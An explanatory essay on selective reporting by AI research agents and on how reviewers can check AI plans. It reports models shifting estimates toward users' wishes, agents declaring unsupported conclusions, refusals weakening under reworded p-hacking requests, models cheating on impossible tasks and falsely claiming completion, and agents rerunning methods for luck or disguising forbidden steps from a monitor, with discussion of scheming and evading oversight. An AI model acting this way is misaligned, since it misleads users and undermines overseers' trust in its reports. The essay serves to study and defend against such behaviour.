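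A user's stated wish for a particular result can also change a model's estimates, even without an instruction to search for that result. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, created data on 50 hospitals, some of which merged, and built in price rises of 7 to 10 percent in three of six departments. They gave the data to 14 models. The neutral request was to determine the effect of mergers on prices, while another began "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". Several of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave much lower estimates under the second request. Across all 14, the models that were more accurate under neutral wording tended to shift their estimates further toward the result the user wanted. The same happened when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops.

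Part of that pattern may arise because they measured giving way as a fraction of the neutral estimate. By this measure, a model that drops from 2 percent to zero has given way completely, while one that drops from 10 to 8 percent has given way by only a fifth. Models that badly overestimate the effect can therefore look steadier than they are. But a user who trusts a capable model's estimate still needs to know that wording her request differently might have changed it.

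### Opposite conclusions that passed review

In these experiments, the instructions pushed agents towards a result or described the hypothesis as likely or unlikely. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents only a short paragraph stating a belief, and told them all to "analyze it rigorously using your best statistical judgment". The questions were whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects weight. On each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 the opposite.

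Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. On immigration, agents with opposed beliefs tended to report effects with opposite signs. The gap between their average estimates was 0.020, about 72 percent of the gap between human researchers with opposed views who had analysed the same survey. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real connection with people's attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

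The logs show that agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and the final choice widened the gap further. For example, two agents found almost the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views treated it as a consistent finding, while the one with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response could be reasonable, but a reader of either agent's final report would see only the response that agent had chosen.

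An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses (86 percent). Miao and colleagues also recruited people with doctoral-level training in statistics to review 40 of them, three per analysis, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78 percent). The reviewers saw a structured summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, but none of the 99 alternatives.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing results came from sound analyses. The reviews are weak evidence of that, because the human reviewers hardly agreed with one another. On average they passed 69 percent of the analyses. Two people who each passed 69 percent at random would agree 57 percent of the time, and the paper's agreement statistic implies that the reviewers agreed about 60 percent of the time. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, which is also about what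 chance would produce if it passed 86 percent of them. Some of the analyses may well have been bad, and even if none were, these reviewers would probably have missed an agent's one-sided search.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and imagines other data, while an m-value holds the data fixed and imagines other analyses. For a reported result t₀, it is

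m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t₀) and (share with a result ≥ t₀).

In the multiverse of the memory study, two of the 24 analyses gave p = 0.04 and none gave a stronger result. Each of those two has an m-value of 2 × 2/24, or about 0.17.

To build a large set of alternative analyses of the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions, logged every model the agents fitted, and kept the 4,392 that passed AI review. This cost about $100. Of the human researchers' analyses, 13.5 percent had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected if they had been drawn at random from that set. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40 percent for the humans and 16.7 percent for the agents. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

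That conclusion depends heavily on the comparison set. If a critic added 56 weak analyses to the memory study's 24, the psychologist's m-value would fall from 0.17 to 0.05 although she had changed nothing. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) raises this objection in general terms, and Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value always refers to a declared set. They found that rebuilding the set with a different company's agent left 93 percent of the results on the same side of 0.05, but two agents can share the same blind spots.

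There is some evidence that AI agents miss methods that human researchers use. Only about 80 percent of the human analyses used methods that also appeared in the agents' set. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that the agents' example analyses varied along seven predetermined kinds of choice. But about a third of the choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' freer agents fitted no category on a standard list, and one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. A human result may therefore look extreme because the researcher hunted for it or because she thought of an analysis the agents did not run.

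In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman (2026) warns that AI could spread the illusion of probability that Rohrer and colleagues discuss. She had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run a multiverse analysis of one of her own papers, and it summarised the outcome as the share of significant results. An m-value can also be mistaken for a probability, in this case the probability that the researcher is wrong. A low m-value is a good reason to ask how she arrived at her analysis.

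*Inference after coding agents* suggests keeping the agent and its instructions fixed and changing the data. Researchers can then see what the agent would have done with other data, which Gelman and Loken's critics complained nobody can know about a human researcher. The memory psychologist could shuffle the labels "trained" and "untrained" 500 times and give each shuffled file to a fresh copy of the agent. If 150 copies reported p-values of 0.04 or less, a result that strong would turn up 30 percent of the time even if training did nothing. She would have to use the instructions that produced her original result, and readers would have to trust that she had.

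Researchers can also limit what the agents see. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), a study of 324 papers, one agent had to finalise the list of alternative analyses before any agent could run them.

### Steady estimates and changing verdicts

In another experiment with the immigration data, telling AI agents that they held a particular belief made little difference. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 20 times each under three sets of instructions. The default set was neutral. The second told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to that hypothesis.

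| Agent and instructions | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that declared support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, stated belief | 18.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, default | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, stated belief | 26.5% | 4 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made no clear difference to either agent. This seems to contradict Miao and colleagues' finding, but their agents had to pick one result out of 100 after ten rounds of searching, and the agents' beliefs made no difference in the first round either. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a plan first, and the table includes every estimate they produced. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposed beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with neutral instructions,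 as Alizadeh and colleagues did. With 20 runs per version, Alizadeh and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The instruction to select changed Claude Code's verdicts much more than its estimates. Eleven of its 20 default plans contained an explicit rule for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significant. When it was told to select, only eight plans had such a rule, and at least ten of the twelve runs without one concluded that the hypothesis was supported. In one run, Claude Code introduced a new rule afterwards, reasoning that 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the predicted direction. As the hurricane study showed, estimates from overlapping data can nearly all have the same sign by chance.

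A check that looked only at the estimates would have missed most of this, because the agent reported its numbers and then drew a conclusion that they did not justify. The user shares responsibility, since the agent was following instructions, but someone who read only the conclusion would still be misled. Codex received the same instructions and barely changed its verdicts, which is a reason not to generalise about AI analysts from one product.

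In the working paper *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions and found that the agents refused open requests to manipulate an analysis. The refusals weakened when the wording made the same task sound like legitimate work. Miao and colleagues, summarising this paper and one by Bertran and colleagues, write that explicit prompting could get agents to inflate estimates, while ordinary or merely directional wording had only a modest effect.

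This kind of refusal protects against users who admit what they are doing. It helps less with a psychologist who sincerely believes that her outlier should be removed, because she would not describe her request as manipulation. It also does not stop a researcher from rewording an innocent request until she likes the answer. Thomas and colleagues address that problem by preregistering for the next model.

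Requests for outright fraud are easier to recognise, but models don't always refuse them either. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test with five classes of request, from an amateur asking where to post a theory of gravity to someone wanting to submit worthless papers under a competitor's name. According to its headline, some models were "willing to commit academic fraud".

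Misreporting could also exaggerate a system's own achievements. For example, a system might invent a training method with a tenth of the benefit of the best human one and describe it as a major advance. A laboratory that had measured the benefit would notice the exaggeration, but readers with only the write-up would not.

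## Do the lessons carry over to reviewing AI plans?

Reviewers of AI plans also tend to have only the write-up. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system, the planner, how to reorganise its emergency department to shorten waits. The planner drafts many options and submits one. The reviewer, who may be a manager or another AI system, decides whether to accept it. In the plan, the planner might report a simulation in which waits fell by 30 percent, without mentioning that it had simulated 20 layouts or that the fall depended on nobody calling in sick.

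The research on science suggests an argument about how to review such plans:

1. Training or search has selected the plan that the reviewer sees, at least partly because it looked good.
2. Looking good and being sound sometimes come apart.
3. The flaws that survive therefore tend to be ones that reviewers miss, even if the planner has no wish to deceive anybody.
4. In science, fixing choices early or exposing the discarded ones did more against selective reporting than reading the final paper did.
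5. Reviewers of plans should therefore fix choices early and ask to see what the planner discarded.

The argument is strongest when a reviewer has to judge a plan by reading it, and weaker when she can measure whether the plan works. Some of the remedies from science are also much less effective when searching takes almost no effort.

### Choosing the best of 20 plans

Let each of 20 plans have a true quality, q, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer can't see q. She gives each plan a score,

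s = q + e,

where e is her error, drawn independently from a bell curve of the same size. She has no bias, so she is as likely to underrate any given plan as to overrate it. She accepts the plan with the highest score.

The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.87, so the winning score averages 1.87 × 1.41, or about 2.64. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The accepted plan therefore has a true quality of about 1.32, and the reviewer overrates it by the same amount.

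| Plans drafted | Standard deviation of the reviewer's errors | Winning score | Winner's true quality | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 2 | 4.18 | 0.84 | 3.34 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

Selection helped the hospital, since a plan picked at random would have had a quality of 0 on average. It also inflated the winning plan's score, although nobody in the example is biased or dishonest. Drafting 200 plans instead of 20 improves the winning plan but also makes the reviewer overestimate its quality by more.

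A second reviewer whose errors were independent of the first's would score the winner at 1.32 on average, which is its true quality. If the two reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second would score it at about 2.38 and seem to confirm the first score. A second opinion from another copy of the same AI model could easily have that result.

The reviewer could also correct her scores by halving them. Given the assumptions, this works for any number of plans. But she would have to know that her errors are as large as the real differences between plans, and in practice she seldom does. The discarded plans are useful partly because they help her estimate how large her errors are relative to those differences.

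More drafts always give a better plan in this example, but this isn't true in general. Suppose that putting more effort into presentation means putting less into substance, so the reviewer tends to overrate the worst plans. If her errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, the top-rated of 20 drafts scores about 3.0 but has a true quality of about −0.23, which is slightly worse than a draft picked at random would be on average.

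### Selection in search and in training

When an AI planner drafts 20 layouts and submits one, it is choosing among them, and a trace log can record the other 19. Selection also happens in training, where developers often adjust a model to favor the kinds of answers that people rated highly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this leaves in place the errors raters didn't notice.

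Bowkis and her or his co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

They examine a proposal to have AI agents do much of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of agents would help assess the next. The end product would be an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong.

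A trace log covers a single run, so it can't show selection that happened in training. A planner whose training rewarded persuasive answers may write a persuasive plan at the first attempt, with no rejected drafts to disclose. Similarly, the laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation inherited methods that had led to many publications, without ever comparing them with others.

A reviewer has to study the planner as well as the plan to learn about this kind of selection. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, and expects people to need both. For example, the hospital could give its planner old problems with known outcomes and count how often reviewers approve a plan that would have failed.

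Some training rewards correct work regardless of how it looks to a human reader, as when a model is rewarded for writing proofs that a computer can check. A reviewer therefore sees work selected for looking good only to the extent that somebody's impression decided what to reward or submit.

### Plans that people must judge by reading

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria, so experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, though people may still judge it well, as they do when deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the hospital's plan, checking that the rota covers every shift is crisp, while predicting whether nurses will stay in their jobs under the new rota is fuzzy, and managers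 may be consistently too optimistic about it.

Carlsmith similarly distinguishes research that tries to improve a metric, ordinary science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He is fairly hopeful about automating the first two, because people have a good record of checking them. Psychology's record suggests that even ordinary science can go wrong for decades, though experiments eventually exposed the problem.

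AI systems sometimes misreport their work even when checking is easy. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 percent of samples. Because the tasks were impossible, these rates are weak evidence of how often the models cheat or misreport in ordinary work.

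### Plans that a measurement can judge

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study for Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on research with numerical targets. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and running training methods to try to raise a score based on three to five public benchmarks (standard tests). The score was a geometric mean, so it fell to zero if a method failed to improve results on even one benchmark.

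Several of the safeguards resemble remedies from science. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The software then froze the paper, so the agent couldn't revise its reasoning after seeing the result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. The evaluator scored only code that the monitors had approved. Journals that award badges for preregistration rarely enforce the plan, so this arrangement was much stricter.

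Chen and colleagues also used the operating system to keep one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents, instead of trusting the agents to avoid it. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The team then picked the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. Because the benchmark was now part of the selection, they also tested the chosen methods in simulated conversations run by an auditing program called Petri. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

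The hidden benchmark and the audit serve the same purpose as the second reviewer in the 20-plan example. They show that much of the improvement was real, though they don't make the winning score accurate. Independence between the tests matters here too, because methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours for which the humans had proposed any. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 noisy scores and so "biased upwards".

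In a separate experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This result is less reliable than the main ones because the agent was optimising against Petri, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

Another monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Among the cheating cases, only lucky reruns reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became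 a method the team reported.

Rerunning an unchanged method differs from honest search mainly in how much of the gain is noise. If an agent tests one method 20 times and reports the best score, the whole gain is luck. If it tests 20 different methods, part of the gain is real, but luck still inflates the best score. The monitor correctly counted only the reruns as cheating, but removing every case of cheating would not have removed the bias that Chen and colleagues describe.

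In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a web version of the work, the team contrasts an "objective benchmark" with a fallible human. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade free-form answers. The team also accepts that all these tests are only proxies for a model's behavior in use, and that the findings may not extend to work that is hard to supervise.

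### The flaws that get through

Suppose 40 plans contain one serious flaw each. Half the flaws are obvious, and reviewers catch 90 percent of them. The rest are subtle, and reviewers catch 10 percent. After review, 2 obvious flaws and 18 subtle ones remain, so the subtle share has risen from 50 to 90 percent. The first round caught 20 flaws, but a second round by similar reviewers would catch fewer than 4.

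Human research is also selected for human approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse with AI agents because training optimises their work for approval more heavily. They add that agents make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

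Agents that share training data and methods may also make the same mistakes, so a reviewer may not be able to treat their findings as independent evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe but all rest on the same untested assumption. Suppose the reviewer starts with even odds, and each paper's finding is twice as likely if the system is safe. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and leave a 0.1 percent chance that the system is unsafe. If the papers amount to one piece of evidence repeated ten times, the odds only double, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 33 percent. Each paper could be correct about its own experiment in both cases.

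Bowkis and colleagues argue for this without comparing the error rates of AI and human research after review, and they write only that AI research could turn out to contain more errors. Their best supporting point is that mistakes in alignment may be unusually hard to correct afterwards. A hospital would notice within weeks if its queues were getting longer. Physicists believed in the luminiferous ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory displaced it. But if an assessment of an AI system is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake.

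### Searching before registering

Registered reports, which a journal promises to publish whatever the results, contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. Preregistration without that promise made little visible difference in psychology, so fixing choices early may not be enough on its own. Trace logs helped an AI auditor find flaws that it missed in the papers, though it still made many mistakes. The closest equivalent of a registered report would be for the hospital to approve the simulation, the patient data and the pass mark before the planner reports how any layout performed, so that neither side could adjust the test to suit an attractive plan.

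If the planner has access to the simulation, it could still try thousands of layouts, find one that passes by luck and only then register it. A human researcher could do this too, but she would have time to try fewer layouts.

Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres studied what happens when that limit disappears. The blogger dyb summarises their 2026 working paper in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*. An AI agent reproduced an economics analysis in 14 minutes, while the fastest human team in a comparable project had needed 40 hours, so checking had become about 170 times faster. To keep false discoveries at 5 percent after such a speedup, their model requires about 7,000 favourable checks, whereas the typical paper in their sample reported 50 regressions. In the model, requiring researchers to disclose more results works better than requiring stricter p-values.

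The figure of 7,000 depends on a single timing of one company's software and on a sample of almost entirely observational economics papers. Fishman and Sekeres, according to dyb, chose an absurd number to show that counting favourable checks no longer works, and don't want journals to demand 7,000 checks. They propose that researchers commit to a full list of reasonable analyses before software runs them all.

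Sekeres explains the problem in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* with a simpler model, in which each check either favours a claim or doesn't. Suppose one claim in ten is true, and a check favours a true claim 80 percent of the time and a false one 5 percent of the time. Five favourable checks would be overwhelming evidence if the researcher had run only five. But if she ran 200 independent checks and showed only five favourable ones, she could find those five for a false claim 97 percent of the time and for a true one practically always. The probability that her claim is true would rise only from 10 to 10.2 percent. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves a similar limit for a researcher who keeps testing until a result is significant and never publishes a null result.

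Sekeres proposes that the editor choose the checks at random from a list that nobody can change after seeing results. In the same example, one favourable random check raises the probability to 64 percent, and two raise it to 97 percent. It doesn't matter how many checks the researcher ran privately, because she didn't choose which ones counted. The hospital could do the same by listing the plan's assumptions about staffing, ambulance arrivals and bed numbers, then picking a few at random to investigate.

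Even a complete audit can fail if the researcher searched among claims before choosing one. Suppose an editor runs all 20 reasonable checks on each claim and requires five favourable results. A false claim passes only 0.26 percent of the time, but a researcher who screens 1,000 false claims in advance has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. Sekeres stresses that his audits work only once somebody has fixed the claim and the list of checks, and that his calculations treat checks as independent when real ones overlap.

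A planner can't tune its plan to data it has never seen, so fresh data are a better defence than a time stamp. The hospital could keep last winter's patient records away from the planner and test the final plan on them once. If the plan failed and the planner kept retrying on the same records, those records would gradually become part of its search for a plan that passes.

### The cost of checking

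All of these remedies give the reviewer more to read. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models an editor who asks for longer and more thorough papers because strong researchers can supply them more easily than weak ones. As drafting gets easier, weak researchers can meet the demand too, so the editor has to ask for still more to tell them apart, and checking the extra material takes up reviewers' time. Similarly, if a hospital demanded an analysis of 500 risks, both good and bad planners could probably supply one within the hour.

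Analysis that takes little effort helps reviewers too. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) used an AI system to reanalyse 20 published studies of American cancer-registry data. The system fully reproduced 579 findings and flagged 55 of them because they might change under other reasonable analyses. Experts examined 10 of the 55 and judged that 9 raised no serious problem, while one might matter and needed more work. Most of the flags they checked were therefore false alarms, but 55 findings are far easier to examine than 579. The experts' results don't show how many fragile findings the system missed.

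### When signs of rigour become targets

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, warns against turning the remedies into a checklist. She reviewed 23 recent papers that link quality to signs a machine can detect, such as preregistration or a result that survives many analyses. She worries about using these signs to decide which research deserves attention, but does not object to automated checks for basic integrity, such as whether the citations exist and the code reproduces the printed numbers.

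One reason is that people who are rewarded for what a reviewer can measure will put less effort into what she can't. If the hospital favours plans that list many rejected alternatives, planners will pad their lists with alternatives nobody would have chosen. Trace logs could become a target in the same way if developers rewarded planners for tidy ones.

Hullman also argues that the signs can mislead even when no one is gaming them. A false result can replicate reliably if every study shares the same faulty measurement, and a real effect can fail to replicate if the studies are too small. Requiring preregistration can discourage exploratory work. She does not think having people interpret the flags is enough, because they tend to rely too heavily on whatever a system highlights.

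She suggests that anyone who introduces such a sign should state what it is evidence of, on what assumptions, and which decision it should change. To illustrate, she calculated how much statistical significance and a successful replication would help a reviewer of psychology studies. Both signs helped to identify studies with a strong signal relative to their noise, but neither helped to decide whether an effect had the right direction, because the reviewer's best decision was the same whatever the signs showed.

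This is a good objection to scoring plans by their outward features. It applies less to checks whose outcome the planner can't arrange, such as a random audit or a test on hidden data. But those checks also lose value if developers keep training planners on the results, since training then favours whatever passes. Some checks should therefore stay out of training, even though developers would learn more quickly by using them.

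### Plans that nobody can repeat

A psychologist who doubts a study can repeat it with new volunteers. The hospital can try its plan in one department first. But a plan to merge two hospitals, or to release a powerful AI system, may allow only one attempt, and that attempt could succeed by luck.

Reviewers can still test the planner on other problems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that people finished after the model's training data ended, so the answers exist but the model hasn't seen them. They also suggest having laypeople apply a review method to tasks that only experts can judge, then having experts grade the laypeople's decisions. Both approaches assume that performance on the test problems predicts performance on the real one, and this is hardest to establish for plans unlike any that people have tried.

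The remedies address different kinds of problem. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence and arguments so far, not measured effects.

| Remedy | Random error | Selection for looking good | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the final plan more carefully | Catches visible slips | Weak, because the remaining flaws are hard to see | Weak, because the planner can write for the reader |
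| Asking a second reviewer | Helps | Helps if the reviewers have different blind spots | Helps if the planner can't anticipate both |
| Fixing the criteria before seeing plans | Little effect | Stops the reviewer from bending them, but not the planner from searching | Little effect |
| Requiring a trace log | Helps to locate slips | Exposes search during the run, but not selection in training | Weak if the planner can hide or disguise steps |
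| Varying the plan's assumptions | Shows which slips matter | Exposes reliance on a lucky assumption | Weak if the planner chooses the assumptions |
| Auditing assumptions at random | Finds a share of the errors | Strong if the list came first | Helps if the planner can't predict or alter the audit |
| Testing on hidden data or in a pilot | Strong for errors that affect the outcome | Strong until the results guide further search | Helps unless the planner behaves differently under test |

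### Adversarial or merely fallible?

In the 20-plan example, nobody works against the reviewer, yet she tends to overrate the plan she accepts, because selected errors don't cancel out. People who discuss whether to trust an AI planner often ask if it is adversarial or merely fallible, and either view can lead her to miss this bias. She may expect a fallible planner's mistakes to fall on both sides and largely cancel, or she may look for an adversary and relax when she finds no sign of one.

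Intent still matters for other decisions, as it did for universities deciding whether to discipline a researcher. Carlsmith explains that if an AI system is scheming, reviewers need higher standards because they face a wider range of threats. The system might hold back good work it could have done, and checking the work it hands over would not reveal this. It might also manipulate people or try to escape its developers' control. A good record in one field would be less reassuring, since a schemer could do honest work there and sabotage work in another.

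A planner can also deceive a reviewer without scheming. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried to disguise a forbidden step so that the monitor would approve it. They were pursuing the goal they had been given, a better benchmark score, and nothing suggests they had a hidden long-term plan. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately exclude isolated misbehaviour of this sort from their definition of scheming, so a reviewer who had ruled out scheming would still have needed the monitor.

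The monitor caught these agents partly because they wrote down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. If developers trained later agents to avoid being flagged by the monitor, the agents might stop cheating, or they might keep only the cheating that the monitor misses. Selection alone could produce the second outcome, and the agents would be as hard to catch as if they had set out to evade the monitor.
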